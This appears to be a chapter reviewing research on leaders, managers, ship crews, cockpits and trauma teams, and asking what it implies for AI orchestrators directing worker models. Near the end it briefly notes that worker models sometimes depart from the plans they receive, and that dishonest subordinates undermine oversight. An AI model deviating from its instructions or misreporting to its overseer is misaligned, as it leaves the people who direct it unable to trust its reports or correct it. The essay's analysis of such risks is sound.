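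Whatever the patients lost need not have been more intelligent than the abilities they kept. A ship with an excellent crew may run aground if the telegraph between the bridge and the engine room breaks, even though the telegraph is less intelligent than the crew.

The loss of fluid intelligence after frontal damage does not show that the brain's controller is more intelligent than the regions it directs, because intelligence tests measure whole people and nobody can test a frontal lobe by itself. A crew that loses its captain may become worse at dealing with new problems even if she was no better at them than her officers, because nobody is left to combine what they know. Removing even an agent as simple as Minsky's Builder would have a similar effect. Damage to the parietal lobes can also lower fluid intelligence, and according to Woolgar and colleagues, the ability depends on several regions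 working together.

A simple cue can sometimes make up for part of an executive impairment. In 2002 Tom Manly and colleagues had people with brain injuries do the Hotel Task while a tone sounded from time to time. The tone gave no information about which job to do next, but the patients managed their time better when they heard it. They still had to use their own intelligence to decide what to do, and had apparently been missing a prompt to use it. A kitchen timer can provide that prompt, but it wouldn't have helped EVR choose a business partner.

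## Do groups do better under more intelligent leaders?

Researchers can give managers intelligence tests, which they can't do with a frontal lobe, and compare the scores with how well the managers lead. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined results from 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrower range of intelligence among the people studied. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means the more intelligent of two leaders is also the better one about 59% of the time.

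Judge and colleagues found that leaders' intelligence correlated about equally well with people's impressions of them and with objective measures of results, so intelligent leaders don't just make a good impression. But leadership was more closely related to how intelligent a leader seemed than to scores on written tests, perhaps because people assume that anyone who leads a successful group must be clever.

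### Too clever to follow

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton argued that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains and tests his theory, which concerns how many people a leader can influence. If members only wanted someone who was better at solving problems than they were, more intelligence would always increase a leader's influence, but by less and less as fewer people were left to surpass.

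Simonton added two complications. People may not understand a leader who is much more intelligent than they are, and he put the limit at about one standard deviation, or 16 IQ points on the scale he used. Members who are more intelligent than the leader may also criticise the leader's ideas and offer better ones. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which the leader is above the group's average, and Φ(*z*) the share of members who score below the leader. The leader's influence is then the share of less intelligent members who can still follow, minus the share who are more intelligent:

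[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

The table gives these shares for a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent and able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 116 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 124 | 24% | 7% | 17 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

The difference is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. So although a leader can be too intelligent under this theory, the ideal leader is well above average, and only about one member in nine is more intelligent. The ideal gap is larger for a group that cares mostly about getting a task done, and smaller for one that cares mostly about morale.

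Simonton's theory assumes that leaders speak at their own level. He thought a leader who simplified things would seem condescending to some members and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could explain a clever plan simply without putting anyone off, the comprehension problem would disappear and more intelligence would always help.

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Of the 379 managers, 171 had complete data, including a score on a 12-minute intelligence test. On average, about eight people rated each manager, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and the manager's boss. They rated behaviour that people associate with good leadership, such as inspiring others, planning strategy and helping subordinates reach their goals.

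For eight of the ten kinds of behaviour, ratings rose with the manager's intelligence up to a point and then fell. The average peak was at an IQ of about 120. The researchers had predicted 124, which is 1.2 standard deviations (18 points) above the average IQ of 106 that they assumed for subordinates. The difference between the predicted and observed peaks could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, fewer than 40 of the 171 were above the peak and only about ten were above 128. The statistical model also had 38 predictors, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. A check that predicted each manager's ratings from everyone else's data did support including intelligence, since leaving it out made the errors 11% larger. But nobody measured the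 subordinates' intelligence, so the study can't show whether the problem was the gap between managers and subordinates or the manager's own high score.

Even if the curve is right, it describes how people see their managers, and Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that very intelligent leaders get worse results. They point to American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlates 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. Historians' opinions may have influenced both the estimates and the ratings. The brightest presidents, however, won office by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that crowds prefer leaders they can understand, even if those leaders govern badly.

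### Giving managers their teams at random

Most studies of leaders can't separate a manager's skill from luck, because intelligent people may get jobs in better companies, where they manage better workers. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, dealt with this by randomly assigning each manager to four different teams. In their laboratory experiment, 555 people, 186 of them managers, worked in teams of one manager and two workers.

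Each team had eight minutes to work on number puzzles, spatial puzzles and verbal reasoning. The manager decided who worked on which kind and could change the assignments at any time, but also had to solve puzzles. A team's score was its lowest score on the three kinds of puzzle. If a team had 20 points for number puzzles, 18 for spatial puzzles and 6 for verbal reasoning, its score was 6, and solving another number puzzle would not raise it. The manager could see the team's score but had to ask the others which kind of puzzle had the lowest score.

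Everyone had already done similar puzzles alone, so the researchers could predict each team's performance from its members' individual scores. They counted managers as good if their teams repeatedly beat the prediction. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.23 standard deviations, about twice as much as replacing one worker with someone one standard deviation better at the puzzles.

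Among managers chosen by lottery, a manager's contribution correlated 0.24 with fluid intelligence and also 0.24 with "economic decision-making skill", which the researchers measured with a game about assigning imaginary workers to tasks. Age, sex and personality predicted little. Each manager led only four teams, so the estimates of their contributions are noisy and the true correlations are probably higher.

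This gives better evidence than the older studies that a manager's own intelligence helps a team. The benefit doesn't come only from being better at the puzzles, because good managers also made fewer mistakes in directing people. In 16% of teams, time ran out while somebody was working on a kind of puzzle on which the team already had at least ten points more than on its lowest-scoring kind. Managers one standard deviation above average let this happen half as often. These managers mostly assigned and monitored work, unlike the managers in Garicano's theory, who solve the problems their workers can't.

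The experiment doesn't establish that managers have to be more intelligent than their workers. Because the researchers assigned teams at random, more intelligent managers also tended to exceed their workers' intelligence by a wider margin, so the correlation can't show whether the manager's intelligence or the margin helped. One way to separate the two would be to check whether the same manager added less to teams with more intelligent workers.

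*How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), the published version, emphasises decision-making skill rather than fluid intelligence. It also adds evidence from outside the laboratory. People who managed well in the experiment went on to get more promotions in their real jobs. In a separate study of a large retailer, a one-standard-deviation increase in manager quality was associated with a 25% ($4.1 million) increase in annual sales per store. That figure is harder to interpret than the laboratory result if the company gives its best managers its busiest stores.

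### People who want to be in charge

In half of the laboratory sessions, managers were chosen by lottery, and in the other half the job went to the people who said they most wanted it. Teams led by these volunteers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams led by lottery managers. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 9% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. It is still surprising that eagerness didn't help, since some of the lottery managers had said they really didn't want the job.

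Weidmann and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. People who wanted to manage tended to overrate their own performance. Among the managers who had volunteered, those who claimed the best social skills did worse on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. An organisation that relies on volunteers to manage therefore has the same problem as Smith's contract net, in which a machine keeps getting tasks if its estimate of its own abilities is too high.

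The researchers also simulated other ways of choosing managers. Those picked for the best decision-making skill were about 0.6 standard deviations better as managers than the volunteers. Since each standard deviation of manager quality adds 0.23 to a team's score, the teams would gain about 0.14. Picking the best puzzle solvers worked less well than picking for decision-making skill or fluid intelligence.

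### Leaders who know the business

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, argues that organisations do better under leaders who have excelled at the organisation's main work. In 2009 she reported that British research universities later improved more under heads whose research had been widely cited. In 2011 she found that leading American hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by other managers. With the economists Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she found that professional basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players.

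These results concern domain knowledge rather than general ability. The coaches may not have been more intelligent than other coaches. A retired star could no longer beat his own players, but he might still judge their play better, or they might take his advice more seriously.

It is hard to know how much the expertise contributed, because an excellent hospital can attract a distinguished doctor to run it. That would produce the same correlation even if doctors managed no better than anyone else. Goodall partly addressed this by showing that a university head's research record came before the university improved, and in basketball the link appeared within a coach's first year with a new team. Both findings make it less likely that success simply attracted the expert, but a rising team may still find it easier to hire a former star.

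Selection can also make expertise look harmful. Suppose a company promotes its best salespeople, but also promotes a few mediocre ones who are clearly good at managing. The best salespeople will then be worse managers than these exceptions, even if knowing how to sell helps every manager. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue (2019) studied sales workers and found that the better salespeople made worse managers. Weidmann and colleagues cite their study as an example of a negative correlation that could hide a positive effect.

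### Groups of intelligent people

A group's intelligence might come from its members or from how they work together, with no leader involved. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, varied tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do. The researchers called the common factor "collective intelligence". It was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence among a group's members, and more closely related to how well members could read emotions and how evenly they took turns to speak.

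If that is right, a designer could gain more by improving how the modules exchange information than by adding a very intelligent module. But in 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak. A few groups that made little effort at anything would score badly on every task, which could make scores on different tasks correlate even if no general ability existed. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported new experiments in which the members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups, while their skill at reading emotions added little.

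A pooled analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues in 2021 covered 22 studies and 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' individual skills did. The number of groups makes this much stronger evidence than the original study, though two of the researchers had first proposed the idea. The factor now looks fairly secure. It is less clear how little the members' intelligence matters, partly because measures of how well a group works together can also reflect how intelligent its members are.

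The studies in this dispute also don't show what an intelligent leader would add. Their groups had no appointed leader, so the studies compared ways of working without one rather than leaders of different ability.

### People leading AI agents

Some of the findings on human leaders do carry over to other kinds of follower. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI agents. The teams worked on problems such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Everyone, including the leader, had only some of the clues, so no one could solve the problem alone. The leader had to question the followers, combine what they knew and say how likely each of five explanations was.

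People who led human teams well usually led AI teams well too. The correlation between their two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Fluid intelligence, decision-making skill and the ability to read emotions each predicted success with both kinds of team. Good leaders asked more questions and their teams had more back-and-forth conversation, but they didn't talk more than other leaders.

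A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while a leader one standard deviation below average solved 10%. The weaker leader's answers were close to those of someone who had learned nothing from the team. Replacing an average leader with a good one raised performance by about 0.65 standard deviations, almost three times the effect in the puzzle experiment.

The difference between the two jobs probably explains much of this. In the puzzle experiment, the workers' own answers earned points, and the manager already had a list of everyone's test scores. Here, the leader had to get information from the followers and then work out the answer. How well leaders did alone on a similar problem best predicted their total contribution. As with language models that orchestrate other models, ability matters most in whichever part does the hardest thinking. The need to draw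 out information may also explain why skill at reading emotions predicted success here, but not among the lottery managers in the puzzle experiment.

Expressing positive emotion was associated with success in teams with human followers but not in teams with AI followers. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better to work with, because they filtered out irrelevant clues and sometimes suggested a better way to approach the puzzle.

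People may also respond differently to an AI manager than to a human one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to an AI's judgements. So workers may tolerate a controller for reasons unrelated to its ability, and their acceptance is poor evidence that it is treating them well.

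### How far the comparison with organisations goes

People differ much less from one another than the parts of an AI system can. The managers in the study by Antonakis and colleagues had intelligence scores from about 82 to 146, a wide range for managers, but all of them could talk with their staff. TRINITY's coordinator is so much less capable than the models it directs that the system doesn't use anything it writes.

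This affects how to read the modest correlations. Suppose a manager's intelligence correlates *r* with results, and somebody repeats the study with managers whose intelligence varies *k* times as much. If each point of intelligence is worth the same as before and nothing else changes, the new correlation is

*kr* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²).

With *r* = 0.24 and *k* = 5, this comes to about 0.78. A quality that makes only a modest difference among human managers could therefore make a very large one among language models. Or it might make no further difference above a certain level. Studies of people can't show which is true.

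Human managers and workers also share a lot of background knowledge that their employer doesn't have to supply. An engineer told to "get us home" knows the captain doesn't want her to burn the lifeboats for fuel. An AI agent that starts with only its instructions can't fill a gap in them by remembering last week's meeting. Simonton's 16-point limit describes communication between people, and there is no reason to expect the same limit between two models.

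A human manager's authority also depends on things outside the team, such as salaries and employment law, so LeCun's experience of managing people more intelligent than himself is weak evidence about whether people could direct a far more capable AI.

The puzzle experiment's method may apply to AI orchestrators better than its results do. A researcher could put the same orchestrator in charge of hundreds of randomly chosen teams, from very weak to very strong, and measure how much better each team did than predicted from its members' individual scores. Repeating this with orchestrators of different ability would show whether the orchestrator's own ability matters or how far it exceeds that of the workers, and would cover much wider gaps in ability than exist between people.

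## Captains and specialists in crews

A crew that fails in a narrow channel or on a landing approach may lose the ship or aircraft and everyone aboard, whereas a laboratory team that fails at a puzzle loses only points. The crew also usually has to act with less information than it would like. Researchers have recorded some crews in enough detail to show who knew what at each moment, and accident investigators have reconstructed the same information for crews that failed.

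### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) describes how the crew of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he calls the *Palau*, navigates into San Diego harbour. In open water, one person can navigate alone. Near land, a team of up to ten repeats the same cycle about every three minutes. At ten knots, the ship covers half a nautical mile in that time.

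Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, set out the main steps.

1. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks between them and read the bearing, or compass direction, of each.
2. They report the numbers to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The three lines form a small triangle that marks the ship's position.
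4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team compares the position with other readings, such as radar.
5. The navigator and an assistant interpret the chart and the log and give orders to the helmsman.

No one on the bridge computes the ship's position alone. The sailor who sights a landmark may read out its bearing as three digits without thinking about the direction they represent. The plotter turns the digits back into a direction but doesn't look at the landmark. The navigator understands every step but works mostly from what others have written down.

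People in these teams made a surprising number of mistakes, and their colleagues caught nearly all of them. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, say the third bearing is part of the reason so many were caught. Two lines on a chart almost always cross somewhere, so if one is wrong, the plotter gets a wrong position with no sign of the error. A third line exposes the mistake because the three lines then form a triangle that is too big. For a landmark one nautical mile away, misreading the bearing by 10 degrees moves the line by about 320 metres, which is hard to miss on a harbour chart.

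The order of promotion also helps, because new sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting. People therefore tend to receive information from somebody whose job they once did, and when a number looks wrong, they can often guess how the mistake happened. The seniors' advantage is domain knowledge, and they don't need higher general ability than the people they correct.

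Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who checks the team's work but does none of the calculations. If the evaluator did some of them, the team might make fewer mistakes but would catch fewer of those that remained. Seifert and Hutchins see the same strategy in the roles of ship captains and airline captains, whom they call "task monitors rather than task doers".

### When the compass failed

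Hutchins recounts how the *Palau* lost steam while entering the harbour, and with it the power to steer normally. A junior officer had been directing the steering under the navigator's supervision while the captain watched from his chair. The captain then ordered the navigator to take control. The crew anchored the ship safely about 25 minutes later. Hutchins credits the navigator's seamanship but argues that nobody on the bridge could have brought the ship safely to anchor alone.

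The breakdown also disabled the gyrocompass, which had allowed the sailors to read bearings from true north. They could now measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To turn that into a true bearing, somebody had to calculate

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + angle from the bow.

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north. If the compass reads 330°, deviation is 2°, variation is 14°, and the landmark is 45° to the right of the bow, the total is 391°. Subtracting a full circle of 360° gives the landmark's true bearing, 31°.

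Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions. But the heading and the two corrections are the same for all bearings taken at the same moment, so a team that adds them up once needs only five additions. The work also splits easily between two people, one finding the ship's true heading and the other adding the angles.

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that when the crew reorganised itself, much of the new division of labour arose without anyone planning it, as each person adjusted to whatever the others had just given them. On his account, the team was using the solution before anybody in it could have described it, whereas people usually assume that somebody thinks up a new division of labour and then puts it into practice.

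This is one crew in one emergency, so it can't show how often teams reorganise themselves successfully. The crew also had advantages that many systems lack. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, knowledge spread across the team makes it robust when one component fails. Still, the captain evidently didn't have to invent the new procedure himself. He had to decide who should control the ship and then let the team at the plotting table work without interference.

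### Captains at the controls

An airliner's captain directs fewer people than a ship's captain and often does much of the work too. H. P. Ruffell Smith (1979) reported on a NASA study in which airline crews flew a full trip in a simulator, with an easier part and a more demanding one. The crews made more errors when the workload rose, but the number of errors varied greatly from crew to crew, as did the time they took to reach decisions and the order in which they made them. These differences seemed related to how well the captain managed the people and equipment available.

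This conclusion is tentative because Smith observed captains rather than assigning them different ways of managing. But every crew faced the same flight, so the differences between crews can't be explained by some having harder problems.

The US National Transportation Safety Board later reviewed 37 serious accidents and incidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew's performance. In an airline crew, one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight and handles tasks such as the radio, and the two usually swap roles from flight to flight. The captain was flying in just over 80% of the cases reviewed.

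To judge that figure, we need to know how often captains fly anyway. If they fly half the time, and we round the share of accidents to 80%, a flight with the captain at the controls was

(80 ÷ 20) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 4

times as likely to end in one of these accidents. If captains fly 60% of flights, the ratio falls to 2.7, and at 70% it is 1.7. Turn-taking suggests a share near half. But captains often keep the hardest landings for themselves, and some airline rules require them to, so part of the difference probably reflects more dangerous flights.

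The same correction makes another figure less striking. NTSB's *Errors made by captains and first officers in accident flights* (1994) reports that captains made 44 of their 49 tactical decision errors, or 90%, while they were flying. But they were flying in about 80% of the cases, so we'd expect them to make about 39 of the errors while flying even if flying made no difference.

The pattern has lasted, however. Becker's *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment* analyses 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020, in which 5,318 people died. Significantly more of these events, and significantly more deaths, occurred when the captain was flying. Some of this difference could still come from captains taking the controls once a flight starts to go wrong.

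Captains are unlikely to be worse at flying, since they generally have more experience. A likelier explanation is that when the captain is at the controls, the first officer, who is less senior, has to correct any mistakes. A captain can correct a first officer by giving an order or taking over, but a first officer who spots a captain's mistake has to switch from helping a superior to opposing one, perhaps within seconds, and might turn out to be wrong.

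Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues note in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* that the NTSB found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of its 37 cases. Such failures made up 54 of the 119 errors it attributed to first officers. The category doesn't separate first officers who noticed nothing from those who noticed and kept quiet, but the details of individual accidents can show which happened. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet began its take-off from Washington in a snowstorm, with ice causing false engine readings. The first officer, who was flying, said several times that something looked wrong. The captain dismissed the concern, the take-off continued, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people.

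That case also shows that handing the first officer the controls isn't enough, because the decision to stop still belonged to the captain. Something similar happened in a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, cites that crash, in which the wind changed suddenly, the captain gave the first officer a wrong order, and the first officer didn't question it.

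Of the 44 tactical errors that the captains themselves made while flying, 26 were omissions, and 16 of those were failures to break off a landing and climb away. These 16 occurred in ten accidents, and in eight of the ten the aircraft was already on an unstable approach, which typically means too fast, too high or descending too steeply. A first officer doesn't have to be a better pilot than the captain to recognise this. Airlines now set limits on speed and rate of descent that an aircraft must meet by a certain height, so the first officer can point to a limit instead of questioning the captain's judgement. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that crews break off only about 3% of unstable approaches.

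### Sending warnings upward

Airlines responded to such accidents with crew resource management, or CRM. United Airlines began the first comprehensive programme in 1981, two years after NASA held a workshop on the problem. CRM teaches captains to say what they are planning, ask for objections and share out the work. It teaches everyone else to speak up, starting with a question and becoming more direct if the captain doesn't respond.

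Crew resource management (CRM) leaves the right to decide with the captain but changes how much the captain knows when deciding. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it tries to give a first officer with crucial information some real authority while the captain keeps formal authority.

A United flight to Chicago in July 1989 is the usual example of CRM at its best. An engine broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems, leaving Captain Al Haynes without working flight controls. The only way left to steer was with the throttles of the two remaining engines, and Haynes had Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, work them. The aircraft crashed on the runway at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. Haynes later credited CRM with saving them. A captain's testimony about one flight is weak evidence that a training programme works, but the flight shows how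 a captain can command while someone else operates the controls.

GAO examined 169 accidents involving major US airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents, the pilots hadn't used the principles of crew resource management correctly. We can't tell how much difference this made without knowing how often crews break the same principles on flights that land safely.

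Evaluations of the training give better evidence. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 of them and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour and a moderate improvement in knowledge. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) had reached a similar view after reviewing 58 reports, but couldn't establish an effect on safety. Crashes are so rare that comparing the crash rates of trained and untrained crews would take a very large number of flights, and warning systems and aircraft improved over the same years. CRM seems to get more information to captains and probably prevents some accidents, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

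### Hierarchy in the Himalayas

Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015) studied 5,104 Himalayan expeditions, with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries, and compared them by how much their countries' cultures value hierarchy. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but also had more climbers die.

Both effects appeared only in group expeditions, not among solo climbers, who have nobody to command or obey. This makes it less likely that climbers from hierarchical countries are simply fitter or more reckless. The researchers also surveyed expert climbers, who expected members of a hierarchical team to coordinate better but share less information and be less willing to speak up. These expectations fit both results, because a team that follows one plan without argument climbs efficiently but also keeps climbing when only its most junior member has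 noticed an approaching storm.

The study measured hierarchy by country, so an expedition from a hierarchical country may still have had an easygoing leader. More ambitious teams also spend longer at dangerous heights, so some of the extra deaths may have come from reaching more summits rather than from silence. The researchers controlled for many differences between expeditions and countries, but the data are still observational. The study also didn't measure the leaders' ability, so it isn't evidence on whether more intelligent leaders do better.

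### Passing the lead in a trauma unit

Command can also move from person to person while the ranks stay the same. Katherine Klein and colleagues (2006) observed and interviewed staff at an American trauma centre. Team members might hardly know each other, and a patient's condition could change within minutes. Any of three doctors of different seniority could lead. The senior ones repeatedly handed the active role to a junior, usually when the patient was stable and the junior seemed capable, and tended to take it back when the patient got worse or the junior hesitated.

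Klein and colleagues call this dynamic delegation. They argue that it lets teams treat patients reliably while training new doctors, although they didn't compare patients' survival under different arrangements.

The senior doctor was in effect a selector who could also choose herself. She had to judge the patient's needs and the junior's limits, and both judgements require medical knowledge, so the trauma unit is not an example of a controller who knows nothing about the work. It does suggest that the person with final authority need not always be the one giving orders.

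### What command adds to expertise

Ships have a very old arrangement for putting a specialist to work under a captain who knows less. A large ship entering port usually takes on a harbour pilot, who knows the local channels and currents far better than the captain does. The pilot directs the ship's movements, but the captain normally remains in command and can overrule the pilot in an emergency. (The Panama Canal is an exception, because its pilots take control of the ship's navigation.)

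The captain still has work to do, because the pilot knows only the channel. Suppose the pilot wants more speed to keep steering control in a strong current, while the engineer wants less because a bearing is overheating. Both may be right about their own subject, but neither can decide the ship's speed from that subject alone. A compromise speed might both ruin the bearing and lose control in the current, so somebody has to choose between them quickly. If either choice would work but delay would wreck the ship, a coin toss would do nearly as well as a brilliant captain. If one choice is much worse, the captain has to understand both reports well enough to compare the risks.

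That comparison requires a view of the whole ship, which specialists lack while they are busy. Hutchins, in a passage quoted in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, suggests that a hierarchy can spread attention across a problem's nested goals. One sailor concentrates on reading a bearing correctly, the plotter on finding the position and the navigator on keeping in the channel, which leaves the captain free to ask whether the ship should enter the harbour at all. The captain needs free attention for this as much as ability. If she takes over the plotting, even as the best plotter on board, she leaves that question to whoever happens to think of it.

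Command also makes one person responsible for the whole ship. US Navy regulations call a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship absolute, and captains have lost their commands over groundings that happened while they were asleep. Being responsible takes no intelligence, but it changes what the captain has reason to do. A navigator can be satisfied with a correct chart and an engineer with a sound engine, but the captain is still responsible if the ship has a collision.

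### Where the comparison with crews fails

Directing specialists may be harder elsewhere than in a crew, whose members mostly want to arrive safely and share the vessel's fate. A first officer who hides a fuel leak, for example, is also endangered by it. Keller and Bazerman's symposium makes a related point about the *Palau*, where everyone's welfare depended on each person doing the assigned job, whatever their mood or their opinion of their colleagues. Military discipline can't fully explain this cooperation, since teams on merchant ships and yachts work together in much the same way.

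Trauma teams show that a crew doesn't strictly need to share a fate, because the surgeon survives even if the patient dies. But the team still shares a goal, reinforced by years of training and the threat of losing a licence. A language model working for an orchestrator doesn't share the project's fate, and the designer can't assume that it shares the orchestrator's goal either. Some worker models depart from the plans they receive even when nobody has given them a rival aim.

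The typical failure also differs. In the cockpit, subordinates who wanted the flight to succeed said too little, so training them to speak up was a sensible remedy. That training would do much less for a captain whose engineer wanted to sell the fuel. More reports from that engineer could even make things worse, because the captain would have no way to tell which were honest.

Crews are also a poor guide to large capability gaps. A captain has usually served as a junior officer and passed many of the same examinations as her officers, so she can recognise a strange bearing or a frightened tone of voice. Even a harbour pilot, who knows the channel much better than the captain, can explain a warning in a few words that she understands at once. Nothing in the record of ships or cockpits shows whether a captain could command officers whose reasons she could not understand.
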